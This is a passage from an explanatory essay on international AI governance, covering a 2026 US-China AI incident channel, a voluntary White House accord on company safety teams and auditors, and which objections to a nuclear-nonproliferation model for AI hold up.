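In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, and they had a further exchange in November. Such a channel lets one government warn the other or ask for an explanation, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident or a cyberattack. It does not restrict who may train a model or buy chips. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the NPT opened for signature, so a channel can come before a treaty. But the hotline did not limit any weapons.

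The US government also has a voluntary agreement with American companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The auditors could give the government practice in checking AI companies, but foreign developers are not part of the accord.

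None of these arrangements is a nonproliferation treaty. They have no rule on which states may have advanced AI and no international inspectorate. Company leaders might accept more than these arrangements require. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

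### Which parts of the nuclear analogy survive

Critics object that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for the NPT or the IAEA to serve as a model. Hatz collects their reasons. Each defeats a particular use of the analogy:

| Objection | What it defeats | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| AI has uses throughout the economy | A general ban on having the technology | Limits on the largest training runs |
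| Software is easy to copy and hard to detect | Accounting for models as the IAEA accounts for plutonium | Accounting for advanced chips |
| Private companies lead the work | Agreements that restrain only governments' own programmes | Inspection of companies, as under the CWC |
| Governments disagree about the danger | The expectation of a near-universal treaty soon | Controls that a few chip-supplying countries can start |
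| AI changes quickly | Fixed thresholds and reviews every five years | Limits that a technical body can revise at short notice |
| Published weights cannot be recalled | Reliance on chip controls after a dangerous model is released | Checks before training and before publication |

The last objection is the strongest, because it applies even if inspectors do their work perfectly. The objection about private companies is the weakest, since chemical inspectors have visited privately owned factories since 1997 and nuclear inspectors also check company-owned plants. The objection about AI's many uses is serious against a general ban on AI but weaker against controls on chips, because the most advanced AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, by an estimate Belfield cites.

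Hatz argues that nuclear history is useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, and proof that governments have seriously discussed radical ideas such as international ownership of a dangerous technology. The warnings are the most useful of these, since a plan that failed for political reasons can fail again whatever the technology. The radical ideas are less encouraging, because governments did not agree to international ownership even after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities.
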